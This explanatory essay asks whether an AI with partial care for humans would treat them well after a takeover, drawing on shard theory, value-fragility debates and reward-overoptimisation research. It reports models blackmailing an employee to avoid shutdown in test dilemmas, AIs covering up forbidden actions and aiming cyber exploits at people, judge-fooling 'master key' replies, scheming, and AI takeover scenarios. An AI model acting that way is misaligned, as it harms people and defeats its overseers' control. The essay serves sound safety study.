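Shard theorists accept that a mind's loose collection of habits may become more unified over time. One of them gave the example of a mind that likes both dogs and diamonds. Daydreaming about dogs at work might leave it with fewer of both, so it would want to become more consistent, and many such minds would end up pursuing a single combined goal. But the mind would examine that goal before adopting it. If it saw that the goal would lead it to fill half the universe with tiny dog-like objects, it would choose another. Turner's story of how developers might train an AI to make diamonds also ends with the AI merging its shards into one stable goal.

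The person questioning this account of dogs and diamonds raised three problems: the AI might mistakenly adopt a goal it would later regret, it might adopt a goal that suited it perfectly but was bad for people, or competition might force it to become more like a maximiser before it was ready. Turner's argument deals fairly well with mistakes, because the AI would be trying to avoid them, but it doesn't address a goal that suits only the AI. If the AI with three shards examined its combined goal, it would foresee a world of people without limbs and see nothing wrong with it.

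Reflection might still lead an AI to treat people better if its care was more varied. Suppose it had a weak aversion to people's misery that was usually active only when someone complained to it. The aversion would have no effect while the AI was designing diamond factories, because nobody would be complaining. But if the AI stopped to imagine in detail the world it was about to create, with people in it begging for their legs back, the aversion might become active and count against the plan.

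But the aversion might not survive, because an AI that finds a conflict among its values can resolve it either way. Soares notes that people who could never kill a hundred thousand others one by one can still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this might decide to care more about distant victims, or might decide that nearby victims had never mattered so much. Baker makes the same point about an AI whose principles conflict with its behavior, which could change either the behavior or the principle. Shard theory does not yet predict which the AI would choose, and its defenders have mostly argued from how people behave.

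In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a forum discussion about models that reason in text before they answer, one participant argues that shard theory describes current language models well but won't describe their successors. The participant thinks the theory fits animals better than it fits adult humans, and that greater intelligence and reflection turn minds into maximisers by default. The person who started the discussion wondered whether shard theory was only ever about an intermediate stage, since one summary of it includes the claim that the more goal-directed shards will take control. The examples given by the theory's defenders seem to support that reading. If so, what an AI's care is like when that stage ends matters a great deal.

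### What would keep care from being optimised

An AI's care could stay unoptimised only if it helped to produce the AI's plans, as Leila's mother's care does, rather than only checking plans made for other goals. Suppose an AI thinks of a trillion ways to make diamonds, discards those that fail a test of human welfare, and carries out the most productive of the rest. If the test has gaps, the most productive plan will often be one that passes despite being bad for people, even though the AI never aimed to cheat.

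The AI would also have to be able to decide that people were doing well enough and stop trying to do more for them. If it put its care into words, it would have to treat those words as a rough description. When a clever argument seems to show that kindness requires drowning the neighbour's dog, people usually conclude that something is wrong with the argument. An AI that trusted its formula for human good over its own reluctance would lose the protection that its many separate shards gave it.

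A mind can reason this way, since many people already do. But people's other goals are modest, and they have never had the power to pursue them without limit. An AI could make as many diamonds as possible without optimising its care for humans at all, and that care would protect people only from what the AI had learned to count as harm.

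## Does a language model's grasp of human concepts make its care accurate?

What an AI counts as harm depends on the concepts it has learned. Suppose a woman asks a current language model to help her sell her father's house while he is in hospital. It will probably ask whether he agreed, whether he was well enough to agree, and who will get the money. The model learned what consent involves from human writing, not from a rule written by a programmer. An AI that used such concepts in caring about people would overlook far fewer harms than one that had only learned to prevent deaths.

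People who find this encouraging reason roughly as follows:

1. Early arguments for the fragility of value imagined someone writing human values down for an AI and forgetting a few.
2. Language models learn concepts such as welfare, consent and dignity from text, in more detail than anyone could write down.
3. If an AI that began as a language model came to care about people, it would build its care from those concepts.
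4. Its care would therefore be just as detailed, and would probably omit nothing important.

Hardly anyone disputes that language models have learned human concepts. People disagree about whether an AI's care for humans would use those concepts, and whether the concepts would still fit a world that AIs had remade.

### Faces and wishes

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a mindless machine that brings about whatever its owner specifies. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building. The machine doesn't understand English, so he shows it her photograph and specifies that she be as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. Yudkowsky also asked how much the family dog should count and whether a frozen head is a person.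 He concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains all of human morality.

Katja Grace's *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019) compares describing human values with describing a face. Someone defining a face in words might forget the nostrils, and Grace thinks leaving consciousness out of a description of human values is the same kind of mistake. A program that has learned from photographs draws nostrils without being told to. Grace expects a learned idea of human flourishing to be somewhat wrong, but much closer than a written one.

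Faces are an easy case, though. AIs can learn from billions of photographs of real faces, but there are no examples of a good life under the rule of AIs. Drawing a typical face is also easier than finding the most face-like image possible. And Grace's argument relies partly on people being able to correct AIs as they go along, which they couldn't do after a takeover.

Barnett (2023) took up the question after GPT-4 came out, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a response to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. In his account, MIRI had long said that it was difficult to specify a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as people would, and separately difficult to make an AI care about that function. He quoted a 2017 talk in which Soares retold the scene from *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom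 to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI.

Barnett thought that GPT-4 had gone a long way towards supplying the function, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer. A year later, he argued that language models usually do what their users mean, so the broom was a poor forecast of how they would fail. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AIs to handle language so well so early.

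### Knowing what is good and being moved by it

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligent AI would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thinks the complexity of human wishes matters because the AI's own goals have to include all of it, and an AI can predict a preference without having it. In 2024 he made the same point in a note added to the top of his essay about the burning building.

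People can also understand a goal without sharing it. We know that sex evolved because it led to children, but hardly anyone has given up contraception for that reason. A swindler may understand his victims' hopes better than their friends do and still not care whether those hopes are met.

In the discussion that followed, one participant asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences rather than having them. Predicting preferences is hard to tell apart from having them because a language model that predicts a helpful answer also gives one. But the same model will write a torturer's lines for a play. Its kind answers show that it has a concept of kindness and often acts on it with users, but not what it would favour if it had power and nobody was asking it for anything. Another participant accepted that current models do care about people's preferences, and doubted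 only that this care would persist as models became much more powerful.

The two sides also seem to have meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant the judgements ordinary people give when asked, while Yudkowsky and Soares meant something closer to informed preferences. An AI that gave the average person's answer to every question would meet Barnett's standard, but it might still fail Leila if the average person thought she should stay away from a school that was bound to close.

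If we assume that the AI cares about people, we have granted that something about them motivates it. Yudkowsky's remaining objection is that what motivates it might be much simpler than its best understanding of what is good for them.

### Which concept would the care use?

A nervous flyer may know that her flight is safer than the taxi ride to the airport and still be afraid. Her fear responds to height and noise, regardless of what she knows about accident rates.

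An AI could have a similar split. A comment on Grace's essay warns that other parts of a system might misinterpret the part that understands morality. Suppose an AI can explain that a sleeping man cannot consent to surgery, but it holds back only when someone objects, because it learned restraint from thousands of users telling it to stop. If it had some use for scans of everyone's brain, it could make them while people slept, since nobody would object.

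In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that learning from people's writing gives an AI a better chance of caring about the things people have words for, but add that "this doesn't help much". They think many entangled mechanisms drive what AIs do, and that human concepts might play a part in those mechanisms without the AI pursuing them as we mean them. Their example is that AIs have seemed to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. A model that did this could surely have explained why it was wrong.

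They also compare the benefit of human data to asking a million monkeys to type only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which makes success astronomically more likely but still practically impossible. The comparison is poor because training is not like random typing, and language models can write out the first act of *Hamlet*. The psychotic users are better evidence, but they show only that a model's behavior can conflict with its knowledge, not that it usually does.

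There is good reason to think an AI's care might use its richest concepts. Someone replying to Barnett observed that a goal's complexity should be measured for an AI that already has a detailed picture of the world. Describing human good from scratch might take gigabytes. But if the AI already has a million concepts, and human good is one of them, picking it out takes only about 20 yes-or-no answers, since 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. Training would only have to connect the AI's motives to the existing concept.

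However, the neighbouring concepts are just as easy to pick out. "What is good for her", "what she says she likes" and "what looks good to someone reading the conversation" nearly always agree. Suppose 64 such concepts fit everyday conversations equally well. Six cases could be enough to single out the right one if each ruled out half of those remaining, but a billion cases on which all 64 agreed would rule out none. And when the people rating a model's answers are mistaken, their ratings favour the concept of looking good over that of being good.

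A sceptic in the same discussion pointed out that "ring a random number and ask whoever answers what is good" is also a very short goal, and nobody thinks it would make an AI safe. Others replied that a stranger would know little about the situation and think more slowly than the AI, whereas the AI's own grasp of human values has neither fault. They are right about the stranger, but the AI would still have to consult its understanding before it acted, even when it had no doubts or the answer was inconvenient.

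### When the concept runs out

For most of history, people's hearts and brains stopped working at about the same time, so nobody had to decide which one determined death. Then ventilators made it possible to keep a heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating such patients as dead. Many countries changed their laws accordingly, though some families still reject the idea. A doctor in 1930 had a good concept of death, but she probably could not have worked out whether to treat such a patient as dead by studying that concept more closely.

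An AI that learned our concepts exactly would also learn their gaps. Suppose Maria agrees to be uploaded, and the next day the upload agrees to let the AI edit its memories. Whether Maria has consented to the editing depends on whether the upload is Maria. Nearly all writing about uploads is fiction or philosophy, and the writers disagree. More ordinary concepts would have gaps too. Many people's idea of dignity partly involves earning a living and being needed, and nobody knows what dignity would require if AIs did every job better.

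Carlsmith describes a related risk, in which the AI's own picture of the world changes. An AI might define lying in terms of one theory of how the world works, much as Newton's physics defined motion. If the AI later adopted a better theory, its concept of lying might no longer apply to the same things.

A gap in a concept isn't an error, and people might accept several ways of filling it, as they accept that different countries have different laws on death. But after a takeover, the AI would choose how to fill it, and its other preferences would probably influence that choice. For example, an AI that could save resources by treating uploads as the same people as their originals would have a motive to find the arguments for doing so persuasive.

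### Strange motives that are reliable enough

Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AIs' motives will be alien in some ways, but argued in 2025 that such motives could still be reliable. Image classifiers, for example, recognise cats differently from how we do, and alterations that no person would notice can fool them, but they are still good at recognising cats in new photographs.

Carlsmith imagines an AI moved by "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Whether the difference matters depends on whether the AI meets those cases and what it does in them. Human concepts of honesty vary too. Bob and Sally might disagree about far-fetched examples, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation need not assume that Bob would lie in it. Carlsmith also complains that people often treat a chatbot's strange outbursts as evidence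 that alignment is hard, but don't treat its good behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is easy.

He is optimistic only if the motive applies to actions instead of long-term outcomes and works more like a filter than a target. An honest person, for example, rules out lies and then chooses what to say on other grounds, rather than searching for the most honest thing she could say. The examples in the AI's training must also be accurate, and the AI must not be scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. He is most confident about AIs of intermediate ability, which would have few opportunities to seize power and which developers could train and test at the same level of ability they have in use.

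Most of these conditions no longer hold after a takeover. The AIs are extremely capable, nothing restricts them, and their situation is very different from training. Any motive they had against seizing power was too weak to stop them or didn't cover what they did, and they may well have been scheming.

A filter could still apply to how the AIs treated people afterwards. An AI that refused to alter anyone without consent could protect people quite well even if its concept of consent was a little odd. But its other goals would keep giving it reasons to get around the refusal. Carlsmith discusses this as the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI that cannot take the plan it wants looks for the most similar plan that its rules allow. For example, an AI that won't alter adults without their consent might alter the drinking water to change the next generation instead.

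A takeover would be evidence that the AI had a distorted concept of consent. Suppose that of every 1,000 AIs developers might build, 900 have an accurate concept of consent and care about it, and 100 have a distorted one. Because people have not consented to a takeover, perhaps only 1 per cent of the first group would attempt one and succeed, compared with 20 per cent of the second. Then 9 AIs with an accurate concept and 20 with a distorted one would end up in power. I made up these figures to show the direction of the effect, which does not depend on them. If caring accurately about consent makes an AI less likely to take over, the AIs in power will be more likely to have a distorted concept of it than the chatbots people know.

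In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says he thinks current technology is unlikely to produce a near miss, such as an AI that cares about love, consciousness and novelty but not music and freedom. He expects an AI whose values look roughly right in training, but whose most preferred outcome outside training is far from what anyone hoped for. Learning rich concepts from text does less to remove this worry than the one in his early essays, that an AI's values would leave out something people care about.

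### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

An AI's concepts would be more likely to stay close to ours in a new situation if they reflected the structure of the world and not just the training data. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, very different minds will end up with many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. For example, nobody can track every molecule in a room, but temperature and pressure are enough to predict much of what the air will do. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis* stresses that this is a strong claim, since it covers aliens and superintelligences. It adds that, if people are lucky, niceness or human values might be concepts of this kind.

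Some recent evidence does show AIs and people converging. *Alignment between Brains and AI*, by Shen, Zhao and colleagues, compared 36 language models and 594 vision models with brain scans of four people looking at photographs. Models that performed better also matched the brain activity more closely, although nobody had trained them to. The abstract gives this correlation as 0.89 for the language models and 0.53 for the vision models.

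A high correlation means that better models resemble the brain more than worse ones do, but even the best might not resemble it very much. The scans also recorded responses to pictures, so the result for language models concerns the kind of meaning a caption might convey. A person who sees a surfer and a model that reads about one may represent the wave similarly but still disagree about whether to stop him from going out in a storm.

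*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a weaker claim, based on biology. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because both need to swim fast. The shape also depends on having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same seas but have no backbone, and they look very different. In the same way, an AI and a person might share a concept only because they learned it under similar pressures, and their versions of it might diverge if those pressures changed.

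The main evidence for this comes from image classifiers. An ordinary classifier usually agrees with people about what is an apple, but someone can alter a few details of the picture so that it reports a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. These were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. For example, to make a classifier see a mountain instead of a cloud, the attack added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. The ordinary classifiers had not learned our concept of a mountain, even though they usually gave the right answer. Changing the design brought classifiers much closer to it, which suggests that such gaps can sometimes be closed.

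Whether "what is good for these people" is a natural concept is much less clear. One commenter on the 2026 essay guessed that different kinds of minds would not converge on the human idea of goodness. Another traced moral instincts to our evolution as clever primates living in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, and thought that intelligent ants might have quite different ones. Someone else replied that instincts and concepts are separate, since humans have concepts of complete selfishness and complete altruism without being either. An AI could therefore learn what people mean by "good" without having a primate's feelings about it.

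John Wentworth, who has done much to develop the natural abstraction hypothesis, thinks the things people care about are very likely natural concepts, but he is less sure that human values themselves are. People agree much more about what counts as a tree than about what is valuable. Values also apply to situations that never arise, so a learner can find out less about them from observation.

Any mind that had to predict animals or people would find it useful to notice that they are trying to do things, and that events help or hinder them, so this general idea may well be natural. What Leila is trying to do is a particular fact about her, which an AI could learn by watching or asking her.

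But predicting people doesn't require knowing their informed preferences. An AI could predict everything Leila will ever say and do without working out what she would want if she knew more, because she may never know more. Every learner is therefore more likely to acquire the concepts of stated wishes and revealed preferences. A language model does have some evidence about informed preferences, because people happen to write at length about what they regret and what they wish someone had told them. There is much less of this evidence about lives that nobody has led.

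### What a test would have to measure

Testers could check whether a model acts on its understanding of consent by comparing its answers about a set of cases with its actions in the same cases. Asking it only to explain consent would reveal little, because almost everyone expects it to answer well. For example, testers could have it schedule a hospital's operations, where the fastest schedule includes patients who have not agreed to surgery. Some have refused aloud, and others are asleep or have never been asked. Suppose the model judges 95 per cent of these cases correctly when asked, but protects only 70 per cent of the patients when it draws up the schedule. In at least 25 per cent of the cases, it then fails to protect a patient even though it can judge the case correctly. If it fails nearly all the patients who have not refused aloud, it has learned to respect objections rather than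 consent.

Testers would also need to know how the model behaves in unfamiliar cases. Carlsmith suggests training an AI on one range of options and seeing how it chooses among others. For example, testers could train a model on cases from present-day hospitals, then have it schedule operations that edit memories or replace parts of a brain. They would compare its choices with the judgments of people who had thought carefully about each case. Where those people agreed, testers could count the model's errors. Where they were evenly split, neither choice would be an error, and testers would have to measure whether the model left the decision to the patient or chose whichever option kept the operating theatre in use.

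## What happens when a model's learned idea of human good is optimised?

Researchers study this question with smaller experiments because they cannot give a language model control of a world and watch how it treats the people in it. Some train a network to score text as people would, then search for the text that scores highest. Others make models choose between groups of people, or train a model to behave well in one kind of situation and test how it behaves in another.

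### Searching for the highest score

To train a chatbot, developers usually show people pairs of its answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people would like an answer. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy, so the theorems about nearly right values suggest that pushing its score too high could make the answers worse.

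Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so they replaced human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly, either by picking the highest-scoring of *n* answers or by training the chatbot further. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising.

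For picking the best of *n* answers, the improvement in the gold score followed a simple formula:

improvement = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The improvement peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and falls to zero at twice that distance. But *d* grows very slowly with *n*, the number of answers searched, because *d*<sup>2</sup> is about ln *n* − 1. If picking the best of 400 answers gave the largest improvement, someone would have to pick the best of about 1.3 billion to lose all of it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

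A superintelligent AI could easily compare more than a billion plans. If its care for people worked like one of these reward models, and the formula still held, people would be worse off than if the AI had picked at random from the plans it would normally consider. But nobody has tested the formula that far, and if there is a worst possible answer, the formula must eventually fail, because the gold score it gives falls without limit.

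Since the gold score fell, at least some of the reward model's errors must have been more harmful than independent noise that followed a bell curve. For example, the model may have given higher scores for a feature that makes answers worse when taken to excess. If the score had been true quality plus that kind of noise, choosing higher-scoring answers would always have raised quality on average, though by less than the scores indicated. With noise as variable as quality itself, each extra point of score would have brought half a point of quality.

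More human judgements help, but very slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons made by the gold model, then searched 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for growth in proportion to the number of comparisons. The pattern remained when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

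In the simplest version of their mathematical model, 300,000 comparisons can improve on an average answer by at most 5.2 standard deviations, and 300 million by at most 6.4. The number of answers worth searching grows no faster than the number of comparisons. An AI whose care for humans was learned from a million human judgements would therefore gain almost nothing by considering a trillion plans instead of a few million.

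In this model, extra searching stops helping at some point but never makes things worse. This is because the proofs use an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its expected quality given the evidence, so an answer that nobody has judged counts as average, however attractive it looks. Too little evidence therefore does not make the fall that Gao and colleagues found inevitable. A reward model can also cause it by being overconfident about text unlike its training data.

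An AI might be equally cautious about unfamiliar ways of arranging people's lives, but it would have to know how good these usually are. An average chatbot answer is reasonably good, but an average rearrangement of a planet's matter would kill everyone on it, so an AI that carried over its expectations from text would be far too willing to experiment on the world.

Shard theorists could reply that all this concerns graders, and that a trained AI need not contain one. But the problem also appears when developers train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, as some do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that such chatbots also got worse when trained too far, and that a formula like the one for reward models fitted the decline. The smaller chatbots relied more on simple features such as length, but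 correcting for length did not fix the problem. Removing the grader therefore does not make the training safe, though an AI whose training stopped at the right moment could still keep its care at that level and never push it further.

These experiments can miss two kinds of error. A gold model only imitates people, so an error it shares with the model that learned from it looks like success. The experiments can also miss rare errors, because the searches are small. If one answer in a million exploited a disastrous flaw, a search of 8,192 answers would find one on fewer than one prompt in a hundred. The measured decline therefore comes from fairly common errors, and the rare ones that could matter most with a powerful AI would hardly affect it.

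### Every word in the dictionary

Researchers can test every possible one-word answer, so they don't have to worry about missing a rare error. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten public reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some models had about 128,000 tokens and others about 256,000. Tokens are the units in which language models read text, including whole words, parts of words, emoji and scraps of computer code.

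In a search of its whole vocabulary, the smallest model gave its top scores to words such as "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "joy". This is somewhat encouraging, because the search didn't end in meaningless scribbles like those of Turner's evaluation-child.

The bottom of the same model's list contains "killers", "massacres" and "ransomware", but also "pathologist" and "blacks". Across the models, Christian and colleagues found that references to some groups, including gay people, Black people and Jews, got systematically low scores. They suggest this may be an unintended result of training models to be harmless. If many of the harmful examples were hateful remarks about Jews, a model could learn to give low scores to mentions of Jews as well as to the hatred.

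This error might make a chatbot avoid certain subjects, and a similar error in an AI that shaped the world could lead it to favour futures with fewer of those people. But greater power alone wouldn't turn the first problem into the second. A low score for "pathologist" as the greatest thing ever doesn't mean the model prefers a world with fewer pathologists, and most pathologists would probably give the word a low score too. Whether the error is dangerous depends on whether the AI uses the same associations to compare futures as it does to compare words.

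Models with similar training also ranked the words very differently, even when they were from the same developer. Two AIs that both seemed to care about people might therefore want quite different things for them, and people could not tell what an AI wanted for them from how its developer had trained it.

When the question asked for something good, the models also distinguished more finely among positive words than among negative ones, and a negative version of the question reversed this. An AI that always asked itself which future was best might likewise make little distinction between an unpleasant future and a horrifying one. This would matter if a war between AIs left it with only bad options.

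Nobody can repeat the exhaustive search on longer answers, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 65 billion answers of two tokens and 17 quadrillion of three. A description of how eight billion people should live would take far more than three tokens. For longer phrases, Christian and colleagues used an optimiser to look for high and low scores. They found similar biases, but an optimiser can miss some of the phrases it is looking for.

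### Are better models harder to fool?

Larger reward models cope better with ordinary errors. In the OpenAI experiments, they reached higher gold scores, and reward models of every size improved with more data once they had about 2,000 comparisons to learn from. A more capable chatbot did not exploit the reward model more. Gao and colleagues compared chatbots of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their answers started to get worse at almost the same distance from where the chatbots began. More optimisation made the problem worse, but greater ability in itself did not, at least over this small range.

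Many developers now ask a general language model to judge answers, for example by comparing a solution to a maths problem with the correct one, but these judges can be deliberately tricked. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes "master keys", empty replies that such judges often mark as correct, such as a single colon or the phrase "Thought process:" with nothing after it. Judges trained to resist these replies did much better. One with 32 billion parameters also judged 95 and 87 per cent of cases correctly on two public benchmarks, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so it was not resisting the tricks by rejecting every answer.

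Some tricks may even work better on larger models. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a weakness that arises because a model acting as judge solves the problem itself instead of reading the answer it was given, and reports that larger models do this more. A similar habit in an AI's care for people would be easy to miss. A very capable AI that wanted to respect Leila's wishes might work out what she ought to want, get it nearly right, and ignore what she had said.

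The evidence so far suggests that better models make fewer of the usual mistakes, and that training can remove a trick once someone has found it. This is useful while developers are in charge. After a takeover, an AI's own planning could produce tricks that nobody had found, such as opening a public consultation and never reading the replies.

### How many lives for one?

Scores for single answers do not show how a model would weigh one person's good against another's. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to infer this by asking models to choose between two outcomes, such as saving ten people in one country or a hundred in another. After many such questions, they gave each outcome a number, picking the numbers that best predicted the model's answers. If saving one person in Japan gets the same number as saving ten in the United States, the exchange rate between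 them is ten to one.

That was roughly the rate they inferred for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They argue that language models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating the biases in their training data. Coherence would make an AI that cared about people easier to predict, but it would also give the AI the consistent ranking of outcomes needed to search for the best one.

Critics object that answers like these shift with the wording. A model that must choose will pick an option even if it has no preference, and describing people as "saved" rather than "left to die" might change its choice. Christian and colleagues found that reward models are sensitive to framing, which makes this objection more plausible. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and its rates may be a poor guide to those of newer models.

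The arithmetic behind the rates is a further reason for caution. Mazeika and colleagues describe the value of saving *N* people from a group with a curve of the form

value = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *a* is how much the model responds to numbers and *b* is a fixed bonus for the group. If two groups have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is *e* raised to the difference in their bonuses divided by *a*. With a difference of 0.5 and an *a* of 1, the rate is about 1.6 to one. If *a* is only 0.2, the same difference gives a rate of 12 to one. A shocking rate can therefore come from strong favouritism, or from slight favouritism in a model that barely notices how many people are involved.

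The rate also doesn't determine what an AI would do, because two AIs could give the same answers in the original survey and still act differently. Suppose each cares enough to provide only 100 places in a shelter, and 100 Japanese and 100 American people need them. An AI that treats the ten-to-one rate as constant gives every place to the Japanese people. An AI that adds up the two curves, with the same *a* for both, gives 50 places to each group, because the bonuses stay the same however it divides the places.

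Unequal rates might never matter to an AI that had enough resources to look after everyone and was willing to use them. They would matter most to an AI whose care was only just strong enough to save some people. They could also matter if an AI was growing a new population and had to decide which kinds of people to make.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

An AI in control of the world would face situations it hadn't been trained for, so it matters how far the good behaviour it learned in training would extend to them.

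Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that models from several developers sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI reads a company's emails and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed the employee. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to stop such behaviour, mostly using the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

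Researchers first wrote thousands of dilemmas like those in the test and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in them. Its rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. With nearly three times as much text, it fell to about 1 per cent.

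Selecting the examples with the company's own model of human preferences worked even worse than the first attempt. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such a setting. It had been trained on ordinary conversations and was least useful in new situations.

Training on examples quite unlike the test worked best. In these, a user facing a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, asks for advice, and Claude gives a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test. It also improved results on a separate, broader audit, where the test-like dilemmas had not helped. Most of the benefit came from having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the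 rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent.

This is some of the best evidence that a learned value can generalise beyond the cases it was learned from. A model that learned why blackmail is wrong while advising others apparently applied those reasons to its own behaviour. An AI that learned in the same way why people want a say in their own lives might apply those reasons even in a world where nobody could force it to listen.

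But blackmail is easy to recognise as wrong. Nearly everyone who has written about it condemns it, so the model only had to apply a familiar judgement in a new setting. Nudging each generation to be slightly more patient might instead look to the AI like good teaching.

Some of Anthropic's results also suggest that the good behaviour belongs partly to the Claude character. Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the dilemmas when the AI in the story had a different name. Kutasov and colleagues found that even the later Claude Opus 4.5 described Claude's beliefs differently from its own. An AI that had seized power from its developers might not see itself as the character they had trained, and it might then lose that character's care for humans.

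*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (Korbak and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The experiment used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs that behaved well, another on the same number about AIs that behaved badly, and the third on neither. All three were then trained to reason about maths and code, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copy trained on good behaviour did best and the copy trained on bad behaviour did worst. On tests of acting independently, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

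One of the conversational tests measured sustained concern for human well-being in fields such as health, education and law, including respect for people's agency. The copy that had read about badly behaved AIs did better on it than the copy that had read about good ones, and both did better than the copy that had read neither. Korbak and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but thought that reading about failures might help the model notice them and so learn from later training.

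Anthropic's experiments with documents went better than OpenAI's. Training on texts about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs reduced one model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. Anthropic has also reported that teaching models the contents of a constitution improves how their later training generalises. Anthropic and OpenAI used different models, documents and tests, so we can't say exactly what made the difference. Anthropic's texts may have worked better because they described the character the model was meant to have and gave reasons for it, while OpenAI's showed unrelated AIs choosing one action or another.

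Late in 2026, Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned that Claude and other AIs had directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. This does not contradict the results from May, which show that well-chosen training can carry over from advice to fictional dilemmas. Lindsey was describing how alignment training usually turns out, with stronger models and in real use.

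Training carries over to new situations more easily when someone can measure the fault it is meant to fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents looked for ways to train away ten faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests. Nobody has a benchmark for whether an AI would quietly take away people's self-rule over several generations, and an AI would first attempt this when nobody could retrain it any longer.

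Researchers who think well of current models can still be pessimistic about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) slightly preferred the coherent extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus to that of a median human, though he found the choice close. If this is right, an AI whose care was as good as that model's might give people something near what they want. But evhub remained very worried about future models. The essay *Returning to ARC* gives a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and says that developers have "only very crude tools" to control how models generalise.

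Tests of good behaviour may also become harder to interpret. Korbak and colleagues warned that training on stories about AI safety might make models better at noticing tests rather than better behaved. Lindsey reported that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so testers learn less from the reasoning that models do write. A model that refuses to blackmail someone may care about him or may have recognised a well-known test, and these two kinds of model would behave very differently outside tests.

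## Would asking people, or leaving them alone, correct the errors?

An optician can find the right lens by holding up two at a time and asking the patient which is clearer. If there are 65 lenses and each answer rules out about half of those remaining, seven answers are enough. An AI with an imperfect idea of human good might similarly let people supply what it had failed to learn. It could make Leila an offer and keep changing it until she stopped objecting. Or it could give her some resources and let her arrange her own life.

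### Correcting mistakes by asking

If a good life has 20 important features and an AI has a 90 per cent chance of understanding each one, it has about a 12 per cent chance of understanding all of them. But if it starts with five mistakes, and each round of questions lets it find and fix 80 per cent of those that remain, it will have an average of 0.04 mistakes left after three rounds. It doesn't need a theory of why people disliked its earlier plans. Christiano thinks ordinary kindness already includes this kind of checking.

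Asking corrects only the mistakes people notice, however. If people never notice two of the five, perhaps because the plan also keeps them from discovering what they are missing, both will remain no matter how many times the AI asks.

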